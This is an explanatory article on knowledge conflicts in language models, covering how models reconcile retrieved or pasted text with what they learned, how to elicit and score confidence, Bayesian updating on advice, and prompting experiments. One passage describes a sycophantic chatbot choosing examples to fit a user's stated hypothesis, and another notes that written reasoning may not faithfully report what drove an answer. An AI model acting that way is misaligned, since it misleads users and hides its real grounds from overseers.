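# Asking language models for confidence and reasoning when new information contradicts what they know

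## Background: models, contradicting information and ways of asking

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. In the process, the weights come to store a lot of factual information. When the model is in use, it also receives information directly, such as a web page from a search tool, a document that a user pastes in, or advice from another model. Sometimes this information contradicts what the model learned. It may be newer than the training data, or it may be wrong, and the model has to answer either way.

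When new information contradicts what a model learned in training, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. The parametric answer is the one the model gives from training alone, without any document or advice in its input. The contextual answer is the one supported by the text supplied in the model's input, which is usually called the context. Elicitation means asking a model to write down something it would otherwise leave unstated, such as how sure it is or why it prefers one answer. Asking for confidence or reasons may or may not make the model take the contradiction into account, so researchers need to test whether it changes the answer at all and whether readers can rely on what the model writes about its confidence and reasons.

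### How one model comes to have two answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the search tool returns a page saying that it does. The medical evidence suggests that it doesn't. deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano (2011), in *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis*, surveyed 215 people whose right hands had been X-rayed. Of those with osteoarthritis, 18.0% cracked their knuckles, compared with 23.2% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The survey relied on people's memories of their habits, but a clinical evidence summary, *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?*, also concludes that it does not. If a model has learned this evidence in training, its parametric answer is "no", while the contextual answer, from the page, is "yes".

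A model's memory can also be the less reliable source. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the models of the day on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. GPT-3, since superseded, answered the knuckle question by saying that you "may develop arthritis". The myth was its parametric answer, so a page reporting the X-ray survey would have been the contradicting information, and GPT-3 would have been right to follow it. A fixed rule that favours either the page or the training therefore gets one of these two cases wrong.

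A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and both its training and the context affect those same probabilities. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied this with prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the capital. They compared the probability of the true city with that of the false one, and also examined the model's provisional prediction at each layer. A decisive gap between the two cities' probabilities appeared only in the second half of the layers.

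Earlier work had sorted attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, into "memory heads" and "context heads". Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found this classification unstable. In a small model, Gemma-2b, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the model's tendency to give the false answer when a single sentence in the context stated it. When a whole paragraph argued for the same falsehood, removing two of those four heads reduced that tendency. It seems that contradicting text affects the same components that recall the fact as long as it is in the input, and that telling the model to ignore the text does not give it access to a separate store of knowledge.

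### Four ways of asking about the knuckle page

Each of these instructions would follow the page and the question.

| Way of asking | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | "Answer yes or no." |
| Answer with a confidence | "Answer yes or no, then give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that your answer is right." |
| Explain, then answer | "Explain your reasoning in two to four sentences, then answer yes or no." |
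| Separate, compare, decide | "Give the answer you would give without the page. Give the answer the page supports. Compare the grounds for each, then decide: yes, no or unsure." |

A model writes from left to right, and whatever it has already written becomes part of its input. In the second prompt, the model gives the percentage after the "yes" or "no", so the percentage cannot alter that answer. Anyone who wants the confidence to influence the answer has to ask for it first. However, *CALIBER* (2026) explains that the position of a confidence estimate determines what it can draw on, so a number given before the reasoning cannot take the reasoning into account.

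The first line of the fourth prompt elicits only an approximation of the parametric answer, because the page is already in the context. A stricter version would ask the question in a fresh conversation without the page and paste the reply into the prompt. The prompt also lets the model abstain, or decline to commit to an answer. If the direct prompt allows only yes or no, any difference between the two prompts' results may come from this extra option rather than from the comparison.

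The step-by-step reasoning requested in the third and fourth prompts is called a chain of thought. Reasoning models, which now include most of the leading systems, also produce a reasoning trace, a separate text that comes before the visible reply. Because the two can differ in content and chat interfaces often hide the trace, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) scored the trace and the visible justification separately in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. Neither text is guaranteed to be a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what determined the answer. Establishing faithfulness requires separate experiments.

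### Confidence and how to score it

Stated confidence is the model's own report, in words or a number, of how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates this report as it does any other text, and researchers have been testing such reports since the early 2020s. Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it produces the reply. Suppose that, when answering the knuckle question, the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to "no", 0.24 to "yes" and 0.04 to everything else. Its token-probability confidence in "no" is then 0.72, or 0.75 if we count only "yes" and "no". For a longer answer, it is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, usually corrected for length.

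*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes token probability as the only one of these signals that doesn't have to be elicited or interpreted. It warns against treating the signals as interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse. Token probability also depends on where it is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measures it in three settings, including after the word "Answer:" and after the word "Guess:", and checks whether the choice of setting reverses the conclusion about which signal is better.

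Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Answers given at 70% should be right 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the main yardstick for its tests of image and text classifiers. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

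ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, a model might answer ten health questions, with 90% confidence in five answers and 60% in the other five. If four of the first five and two of the second five are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

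Discrimination is a different property, namely how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Its common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin and 1 is perfect. The same ten answers, six of them right, can score very differently on the two measures:

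| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to five answers (four right), 60% to five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 60% to all ten | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% to the six right answers, 50% to the four wrong ones | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The middle row can be misleading. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Such a number is useless in a knowledge conflict, because the model would give 60% confidence to both the knuckle myth and its refutation.

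*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for a signal taken from the model's behaviour, a negligible difference. This comparison is approximate because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal. The behavioural signal, however, had more than twice the resolution, a measure of how much accuracy varies with the signal. Good calibration can't be assumed, either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

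### What models do when nobody asks for more

The early experiments on knowledge conflict used the direct prompt or something like it, and their results seemed to contradict each other. The experiments are now dated, but the disagreement between them has shaped most later work.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by swapping names in passages. For example, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, then asked whom the US fought in the First World War. Using only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, they computed a memorization ratio, which is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers. The main model, Google's T5, gave the original answer up to 20%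 of the time after training on one question set, Natural Questions, and up to 75% after training on another, NewsQA. When the question or its answer had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

This does not establish how stubborn language models are in general, because the "memory" here came largely from the question sets themselves. For questions whose answers did not occur in the training set, the ratio was much lower. Training had also encouraged the model somewhat to ignore passages, since it relied more on memory when the training passages were less relevant. When Longpre and colleagues added name-swapped examples to the training data, the ratio on the Natural Questions training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. They also found early evidence that the conflict affects token-probability confidence,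 which was higher on the original passage than on the altered one in about 74% of cases from the training set, compared with the roughly 50% expected if there were no effect.

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made passages inconsistent. A swapped passage might tell the model that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, though everything except the word "London" still fits Washington. So they first asked each of eight models for its answer and the background to it, then chose a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a fluent false passage from scratch to support it. They kept only cases where a separate model confirmed that each passage supported its answer and where the tested model repeated its own answer when shown its own background text.

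The models mostly kept their memorised answers when shown swapped names, but mostly gave them up when shown fluent passages. On a set of questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 had a ratio of 8.9% when shown only two false passages. A fluent but false page about knuckle cracking could even cite a true fact, mentioned by deWeber and colleagues, that cracking a joint takes enough force to damage cartilage in principle.

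The ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4 when a passage supporting the model's own answer was shown alongside the false one. For GPT-4, it reached about 80% on the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues called this confirmation bias, although it is not obviously wrong for a model to weigh two opposed passages against what it learned in training. The order of the passages also affected the results, which is harder to defend. Llama2-7B kept its answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came second.

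Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that the two studies never contradicted each other. When the model is given a single document, whether it follows that document depends on the text's quality, above all its coherence. When the model's own answer also appears, either in a second passage or in something the model has already written, the outcome depends on how well established the fact is in training, with the popularity of its subject used as a proxy. When the instruction names the source to use, the instruction determines which source the model follows. On this view, Longpre's and Xie's single-document experiments both belong to the first situation and differ in the quality of the text, while Xie's paired passages belong to the second.

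Jeripity Venkata tested the scheme by asking five models 450 factual questions, each paired with a false one-sentence document, and repeated part of the test on 100 questions with explicit instructions. The figures are the shares of cases in which the model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer first | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
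| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. As the scheme predicts, a fact's popularity mattered when Claude had first stated its own answer. It then gave up that answer for 95% of the most obscure third of the facts and 72% of the best-known third.

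The reconciliation is plausible, but the experiment supports some parts of it better than others. The effect of the instruction is large and clear. The experiment did not test the role of evidence quality, which the argument about Longpre and Xie depends on entirely, because every document was the same kind of bare assertion. The paper's figure of 47% reliance on memory is also a poor summary of Longpre's results, which ranged from 20% to 75% depending on the training set. Finally, the middle condition included a notice that a new source disagreed, while the condition with only the document did not. Some of the drop may therefore come from pointing out the contradiction, which is itself a mild form of elicitation.

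Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models false information about countries' capitals. Replacing a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, with a median increase in probability of 0.19. Only 17 of the 31 were clearly less likely to give the false capital when the country was better known, and this effect vanished in the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Luo and colleagues found that five 2026 models still adopted the document's answer in most cases on all but one of their question sets.

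Among the 31 models, the wording of the question and irrelevant text in the prompt also affected whether a model answered from memory or from context. Changing the question from "What is the capital of…?" to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of…" changed Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the older Pythia family, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of contextual answers from 29% to 93%, but in several newer models such filler had the opposite effect. Asking for a confidence or an explanation also changes the wording and adds text. If the answer to the knuckle question shifts after such a request, these changes to the prompt may be the cause, rather than any weighing of the evidence. Only a comparison with an equally long prompt that asks for something irrelevant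 can begin to separate the two explanations.

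## Theory: what a rational reconciliation needs

Judging whether a model has weighed contradicting information well requires knowing how far its answer should have moved. Checking whether the final answer is true is not enough. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a revision by the support available when the model made it, since a claim can be true without good support or false despite it. Their ideal is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, based on the claim's earlier probability and how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true or false.

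### One adviser with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used a setting simple enough to calculate. They asked models two-option questions, such as which of two latitudes belongs to a city, and then showed them the answer of another language model along with its accuracy. (The adviser was fictitious, so the experimenters could choose both.) Suppose a model puts 80% on option B and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks A. Such an adviser picks A 30% of the time when B is right and 70% of the time when A is right, so

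P(B, given that the adviser picks A) = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%

The model should keep B, with less confidence. Had the adviser picked B, the same calculation would give 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or about 90%.

A rational model gives the adviser's agreement and disagreement equal weight, even though disagreement lowers its confidence by 17 percentage points and agreement raises it by only 10. The difference comes from the percentage scale. The model's initial confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the adviser's accuracy of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Agreement therefore multiplies the model's odds by 7/3, and disagreement divides them by 7/3. Either way, the natural logarithm of the odds changes by 0.85.

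| Situation | Odds on B | Log-odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 4.00 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Adviser picks A | 1.71 | 0.54 | 63% |
| Adviser picks B | 9.33 | 2.23 | 90% |

Comparing the two shifts in percentage points would therefore make a perfectly rational model appear to overreact to criticism. Kumaran and colleagues instead compared each observed change with the change Bayes' rule prescribes, and still found that the models gave too much weight to contradicting advice.

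The symmetry holds only when there are two options and the adviser is equally accurate on both. With four options, a mistaken adviser has three wrong answers to choose from, so agreement is less likely to be a coincidence. If the model spreads its remaining 20% evenly and the adviser spreads its errors evenly, disagreement divides the odds on B by 3, while agreement multiplies them by 7.

Philosophers have studied the same problem as a question about people. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying the two parties' odds, which gives the same 63% and 90%. Averaging the probabilities would give 55% after disagreement and 75% after agreement, so the model would become less sure of B on learning that somebody else had also chosen it. In an example they borrow, a doctor is 97% sure of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague,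 working independently, is 96% sure of the same one. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence slightly, while multiplying the odds raises it to 99.9%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) defends multiplying the odds by arguing that, for opinions about objective chances, it amounts to adding the other person's evidence to one's own.

That justification fails if both parties have the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If one friend reports an 80% chance of sun, the others learn nothing, and multiplying the odds would count the local climate twice. The correction is to divide out the evidence the parties share. In the latitude example, if the adviser's 70% for B came entirely from data that the model had also learned from, the adviser's agreement should leave the model at 80%.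 Kumaran and colleagues told their models that the adviser had trained on exactly the same dataset, so it is doubtful that the two were fully independent.

Web pages often copy one another, and a page may repeat a myth that was already in the training text. A source can also lose its independence when someone selects what it contains. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses a chatbot that picks examples to fit a hypothesis the user has stated. A user who treats those examples as independent becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth, even if the user reasons flawlessly. A search tool that retrieves pages because they match the wording of a user's claim could have a similar effect.

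"70% accurate" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the adviser picks A 70% of the time when A is right, as in the calculation above, or that A has a 70% chance of being right once the adviser has picked it, with everything else taken into account. In the second case, the model should lower its confidence in B to 30% and switch to A. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt gave the adviser's accuracy on the dataset and added that its answer had "a 70% chance of being correct", so a model that switched may have read the number the second way.

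### Two fallible sources and the option to abstain

In a two-option question, disagreement guarantees that one party is right. Most knowledge conflicts offer no such guarantee, since a document and a model can both be wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, set out a decision model for this case. The context supports one answer and the model's own knowledge another, and the system may commit to an answer or abstain. When the two answers differ, Bayes' rule gives

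log (chance that the context is right ÷ chance that the model is right) = prior + evidence

The prior is the logarithm of that same ratio before anyone looks at the particular case. It depends on the deployment (the setting in which the system is used), because some search tools return many more false pages than others. The evidence term is the logarithm of a second ratio, the probability of the observed evidence if the context is right divided by its probability if the model is right.

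Suppose that when the document and the model disagree in one deployment, the document is right 45% of the time, the model 30% and neither 25%. The prior odds favour the document over the model by 3 to 2. Now suppose the model gives the same answer every time it is asked in a fresh conversation without the document, and that this is five times as likely when the model is right as in either of the other cases. The odds now favour the model over the document by 10 to 3, and the model's answer has a 68% chance of being right.

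Pham Van and Tran award 1 point for a right answer, subtract 1 for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability q of being right is then worth 2q − 1 on average, which is positive only when q is above 50%. Before the repeated questioning, the best available answer was the document's, but its probability of being right was only 45%, so the system should have abstained. After the questioning, the model's answer has a 68% probability of being right, so the system should give that answer.

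The confidence a model needs before answering rises with the penalty for a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and subtracting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (they list 2, apparently a slip) and 9 at 90%. A model that is 63% confident after the adviser disagrees should therefore answer at the 50% threshold and abstain at the other two. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and points out that such a rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its true chance of success.

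Many tests give models no incentive to admit uncertainty. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading as their main measure. A conflict experiment graded this way would count a model's justified "unsure" as a failure.

### Why a fixed rule scores on a straight line

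Many methods for handling conflicts use a rule chosen in advance, such as trusting the document. Suppose a rule scores +70 on questions with right documents and −70 on questions with wrong ones, where the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a share π of the documents is right, its overall score is

70π − 70(1 − π) = 140π − 70

This is a straight line that passes through zero when half the documents are right. The numbers are realistic. On GRACE, a benchmark that pairs each question with both correct and altered facts, Pham Van and Tran measured +70.5 and −63.9 when a plain prompt let Qwen3.5-35B-A3B use both the facts and its own knowledge. FaithfulRAG, a method designed to follow the context, scored +71.4 and −74.1. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory, scored about +40 and −8, so its line is much flatter.

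| Share of right documents | Trust the document (+70/−70) | Start from memory (+40/−8) | Always abstain | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −56 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −35 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 75% | 35 | 28 | 0 | 35 |
| 90% | 56 | 35 | 0 | 56 |

Plotted against π, the scores in the last column form a curve that bends upwards, and no single rule achieves the best score at every π. Pham Van and Tran prove more generally that the best score someone who knows π can get is a convex function of π, because at each point it is the highest of many straight lines. In practice, this means that knowing each source's reliability can give a better score than knowing only the average. For example, a company might take half its pages from a search tool that is right 90% of the time and half from one that is right 10% of the time. If the company knows only the average,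 50%, it does best to start from memory, and it scores 16. If it knows which tool supplied each page, it can trust the good tool's pages and abstain on the others, for an average of 28.

A straight line is not a defect in itself. If a rule recognised every false page, abstained on those and followed the rest, its score would also rise in a straight line, from 0 when no page is right to +100 when all are, and it would need no prior. The prior matters to the extent that the evidence in individual cases is indecisive.

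### Why the size of a disagreement does not show who is right

It is tempting to let the strength of the conflict determine how much to trust the document. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, do this at the level of token probabilities. The model computes its next-token probabilities twice, with and without the document. The method then exaggerates the difference between them:

adjusted probability ∝ p(with) × [p(with) ÷ p(without)]^α

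With α = 0, the document has only its ordinary effect, and a larger α pushes the answer further toward the document. An earlier method, context-aware decoding (CAD), fixes α in advance. AdaCAD instead sets α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the mean of the two distributions' distances from their average.

On the knuckle question, a model without the page gives "no" 80% and "yes" 20%, and the mistaken page reverses these figures. The divergence is 0.19 (in natural logarithms), and AdaCAD raises the wrong answer, "yes", from 80% to 87%. A model that learned the myth and then reads a page reporting the X-ray survey moves from 80% "yes" to 80% "no". The divergence is again 0.19, because swapping the two distributions leaves it unchanged, so AdaCAD raises the correct answer, "no", by the same amount, to 87%.

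Pham Van and Tran prove that if a signal is statistically independent of which source is right, no rule that uses the signal can score better on conflicts than the best rule that ignores it. But symmetry alone does not guarantee that independence. If a model were 95% confident in its true beliefs and 60% confident in its false ones, contradicting documents might well produce larger divergences when the model was right. Whether real models behave this way has to be tested.

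They checked it with Llama-3.1-8B on GRACE by measuring AdaCAD's weight at the first token of the answer. When the context was wrong, the weight averaged 0.375 if the model could answer correctly without the context and 0.367 if it could not, a difference well within the range expected by chance. For Qwen, the divergence that AdaCAD uses as its weight averaged 0.169 in both cases. The effects are visible in the 267 cases where Llama knew the answer and the context was wrong.

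| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% |
| CAD (α fixed at 1) | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% |

Amplifying the document turned abstentions into errors and recovered almost none of the model's knowledge. When the model received correct contexts for the questions it knew, it answered 92.8% correctly with AdaCAD and 81.1% with the plain prompt. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, in which AdaCAD beat CAD by an average of 14 percentage points across six question sets. They supplied the reference passage for most of those sets, so following the context was usually correct.

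The check is not conclusive. It compares cases where only the model is right with cases where both sources are wrong, but the odds formula requires a comparison with cases where only the context is right. The weight was also 0.069 higher for a wrong context than for the correct version of the same question. Since correct contexts often agree with the model, this gap may reflect whether the sources conflict rather than which one is wrong. The result also depends on which tokens are used to measure the weight. AdaCAD's score on wrong contexts fell from −38 in the third of cases with the lowest first-token weights to −79 in the highest third, but this trend disappeared when Pham Van and Tran averaged the weight over all tokens.

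The argument does not cover every adaptive method either. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes CoCoA, which also uses how much the model's uncertainty changes after it reads the document and how sharply the document favours one answer. These signals are not symmetric, so they could in principle indicate which source to trust, but only if more certain answers were more often correct, which is what discrimination measures.

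### What elicitation has to supply

A rational reconciliation first needs separate evidence about each source, which a single confidence reported after the model has read everything cannot provide. A final 63% for B could come from a model that began at 80% and met a 70% adviser, or from one that began at 94% and met a 90% adviser. Finding the model's original confidence requires asking before the contradiction appears, or in a separate conversation. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) asks with the document in view, so it does not count the reply as a context-free parametric answer.

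This distinction can change the decision. Suppose the adviser has already lowered the model's confidence in B from 80% to 63%, and the model reports 63% as its own confidence. If the next step combines this number with the adviser's 70% accuracy, it counts the advice twice, so confidence in B falls to 42% and the model switches to A.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated. Suppose a model gives 95% to answers that are right 80% of the time, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's revised confidence is then 89% instead of 63%, and it looks stubborn although it has applied Bayes' rule correctly. *BASIL* (2025) calculates the rational revision from the model's own probabilities, so it tests whether the model is consistent, not whether those probabilities are accurate. Calibration alone is not sufficient, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always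 reports 60% confidence is calibrated, but would give way to the same adviser every time, including on the questions it knows best.

Asking for reasons is relevant to the evidence term. An explanation helps if it identifies something that would be more likely if one source were right than if the other were, such as a survey with a described method or a page newer than the training data. Restating that the page and the model disagree adds nothing, because they would disagree whichever one was wrong.

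Finally, the decision needs a prior on how reliable the context is. The model cannot work this out from a single page, so the user or developer has to supply it, or the system has to estimate it from past cases where the correct answer was later confirmed.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The straight-line argument assumes that deployments differ only in their share of right documents. This means right and wrong documents must each look the same everywhere. A forger who imitates medical journals breaks this assumption, since features that used to indicate reliability no longer do. A change of format can also break it. Pham Van and Tran trained a component on graph facts to estimate each answer's chance of being right, then applied it to ordinary text. With Llama, its estimates averaged 49%, but only 18% of the answers were right.

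The prior is hard to know. Pham Van and Tran's system lets the user set it, and they report results with the setting matched to the true share of right contexts. With Qwen and an even mix of right and wrong contexts, the true prior did slightly worse than a false one. The matched setting of 50% scored about 37, while the scores reported for a setting of 25% (64.3 on right contexts and 17.9 on wrong ones) average 41. One possible reason is that a quarter of the training contexts contained only correct facts while others mixed the right answer with a wrong one, so 25% understated how often the context's answers were right. Matching the setting helped by two to three points when the share of right contexts was 10% or 90%, but most of the system's advantage over fixed rules must have come from better evidence about the model's knowledge.

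Experimenters also choose the prior, usually without telling the model. Jeripity Venkata used only false documents, as many conflict studies do. Suppose a model has learned that documents are right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If it is 80% sure of "no" and reads a false document supporting "yes", it should become 83% sure of "yes", so adopting the falsehood would be rational. But a model that is 99.9% sure of "no" should still be 98% sure after reading the same document, so ordinary trust in documents cannot justify changing its answer about a well-known capital city.

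The scoring rule assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the aim is to give the true answer. A false "yes" about knuckles does much less harm than a false "yes" about whether two medicines are safe together, so the two questions need different thresholds. Sometimes the user does not want the real-world answer. Jeripity Venkata gives the example of a document that names David Nutter as the director of a film that the model attributes to Gus Trikonis. If the user asks who directed it "based on this document", the correct reply is Nutter, but a score based on real-world truth would mark it wrong.

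## Experiments that ask the model to explain its reasoning

Some of the earliest prompts for knowledge conflict were designed to make models always follow a supplied text, even when it contradicted their training, as they should when extracting facts from a recent news story. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this mainly by presenting the text as somebody's statement. The prompt begins "Bob said", quotes a passage about a Super Bowl halftime show, and asks who performed "in Bob's opinion". When the passage named Bosco instead of Lady Gaga, GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain question and "Bosco" to the question about Bob's opinion.

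They also tried putting up to 16 worked examples before the question. In the counterfactual examples, the passage contained a false fact and the answer repeated it. To test both methods, they swapped names in passages, as Longpre and colleagues had done, and kept only questions the model answered correctly without a passage. The table gives GPT-3.5's memorization ratio.

| Wording of the question | No examples | Ordinary examples | Counterfactual examples |
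|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| "in Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion plus an instruction to read the text | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Counterfactual examples reduced the model's reliance on memory more than any change of wording did. Ordinary examples increased it, perhaps because the model could answer many of them without reading the passage. The full method did not lower accuracy on unaltered passages, where 92.7% of replies contained the right answer, compared with 92.1% for the plain question without examples.

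None of these prompts includes a request for reasons, and the question about Bob avoids the conflict between the context and what the model knows. If Bob says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then "yes" correctly reports Bob's opinion, even if X-rays show he is wrong. Zhou and colleagues state that they assume the context is reliable. The method works well when it is, but it cannot help a model decide whether to believe the context.

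### Reasons written into the passage

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, examined how persuasive text affects models across different tasks. They began with questions that had two answers supported by real documents, such as what most residents of a village called Kodimunai do for a living. To find the model's parametric answer, they asked it in several wordings whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then used the document supporting the rejected answer as the contradicting passage.

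GPT-4o wrote two variants of each contradicting passage, one implausible and one with an added explanation of why its answer was right. For example, when a model believed that most villagers fished, GPT-4o wrote in the explained version that they had moved into computing and medicine because of better education and nearby cities. Sun and colleagues used the passages in five tasks: copying out the relevant sentence, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, combining the passage with memory, and reporting the claims in two opposed passages. The table shows how accurately the five open models answered only from the passage and only from memory.

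| Model | Passage only: plain | Passage only: explained | Memory only: plain | Memory only: explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 42.2% | 18.4% | 6.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 11.9% | 7.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0% | 20.2% | 31.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 57.4% | 48.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2% | 85.5% | 25.7% | 4.1% |

Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to add explanations, which they call "rationales", to the evidence, and left the instructions to the tested models unchanged. The rationales pulled answers toward the passage. That helped four of the five models when they were supposed to answer from the passage and hurt all five when they were supposed to answer from memory. Because the tested models read the rationales rather than writing their own, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of chain of thought.

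Some of that effect may not come from the argument's content. When Sun and colleagues repeated the plain passage until it was as long as the explained one, models followed it about as well in the passage-only task and kept their own answers more often in the memory-only task. But when models were supposed to report the answers from two opposing passages, repetition raised the share of errors that gave only the contradicting passage's answer from 23% to 48%, while the explanation left it at 23%.

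GPT-5.2 had trouble ignoring even the plain passage. In the memory-only task it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. This looks inconsistent with Jeripity Venkata's finding that GPT-5.5 adopted only 6% of false answers when told to use its own knowledge, but the studies used different materials as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata used one-sentence falsehoods about settled facts, while Sun and colleagues used real documents on questions with two defensible answers and counted the model's earlier answer as correct. Some of GPT-5.2's "errors" may have been reasonable changes of mind, although it had been told to disregard the passage.

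### Context-Driven Decomposition

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* tests written reasoning directly. Its method, Context-Driven Decomposition, is a prompt with five steps, much like the "separate, compare, decide" instruction for the knuckle page. Applied to that page, the steps would go as follows:

1. Extract the answer that the page implies ("yes").
2. State the model's own answer ("no").
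3. Compare the two and note whether they conflict.
4. If they do, isolate the premise that causes the conflict, here that cracking a joint wears it out, and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give the most factually reliable answer.

The researchers took 2,250 questions from three existing sets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter the accompanying passages in one of four ways. They then tested the same model on the altered passages.

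| Prompt | Swapped name | Logical contradiction | Shifted time | Distracting evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question without a passage | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Plain prompt with the passage | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| "Think step-by-step" | 62.0% | 61.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| Instruction to check for conflict | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
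| Full decomposition | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

A general request for reasoning made almost no difference. Instructing the model to check for conflict, and to prefer the more reliable information whenever the passage contradicted well-established knowledge, raised accuracy by 10.5 points. This prompt also included an instruction not to write any intermediate reasoning, so the model achieved about two thirds of the improvement from full decomposition without writing out its reasons.

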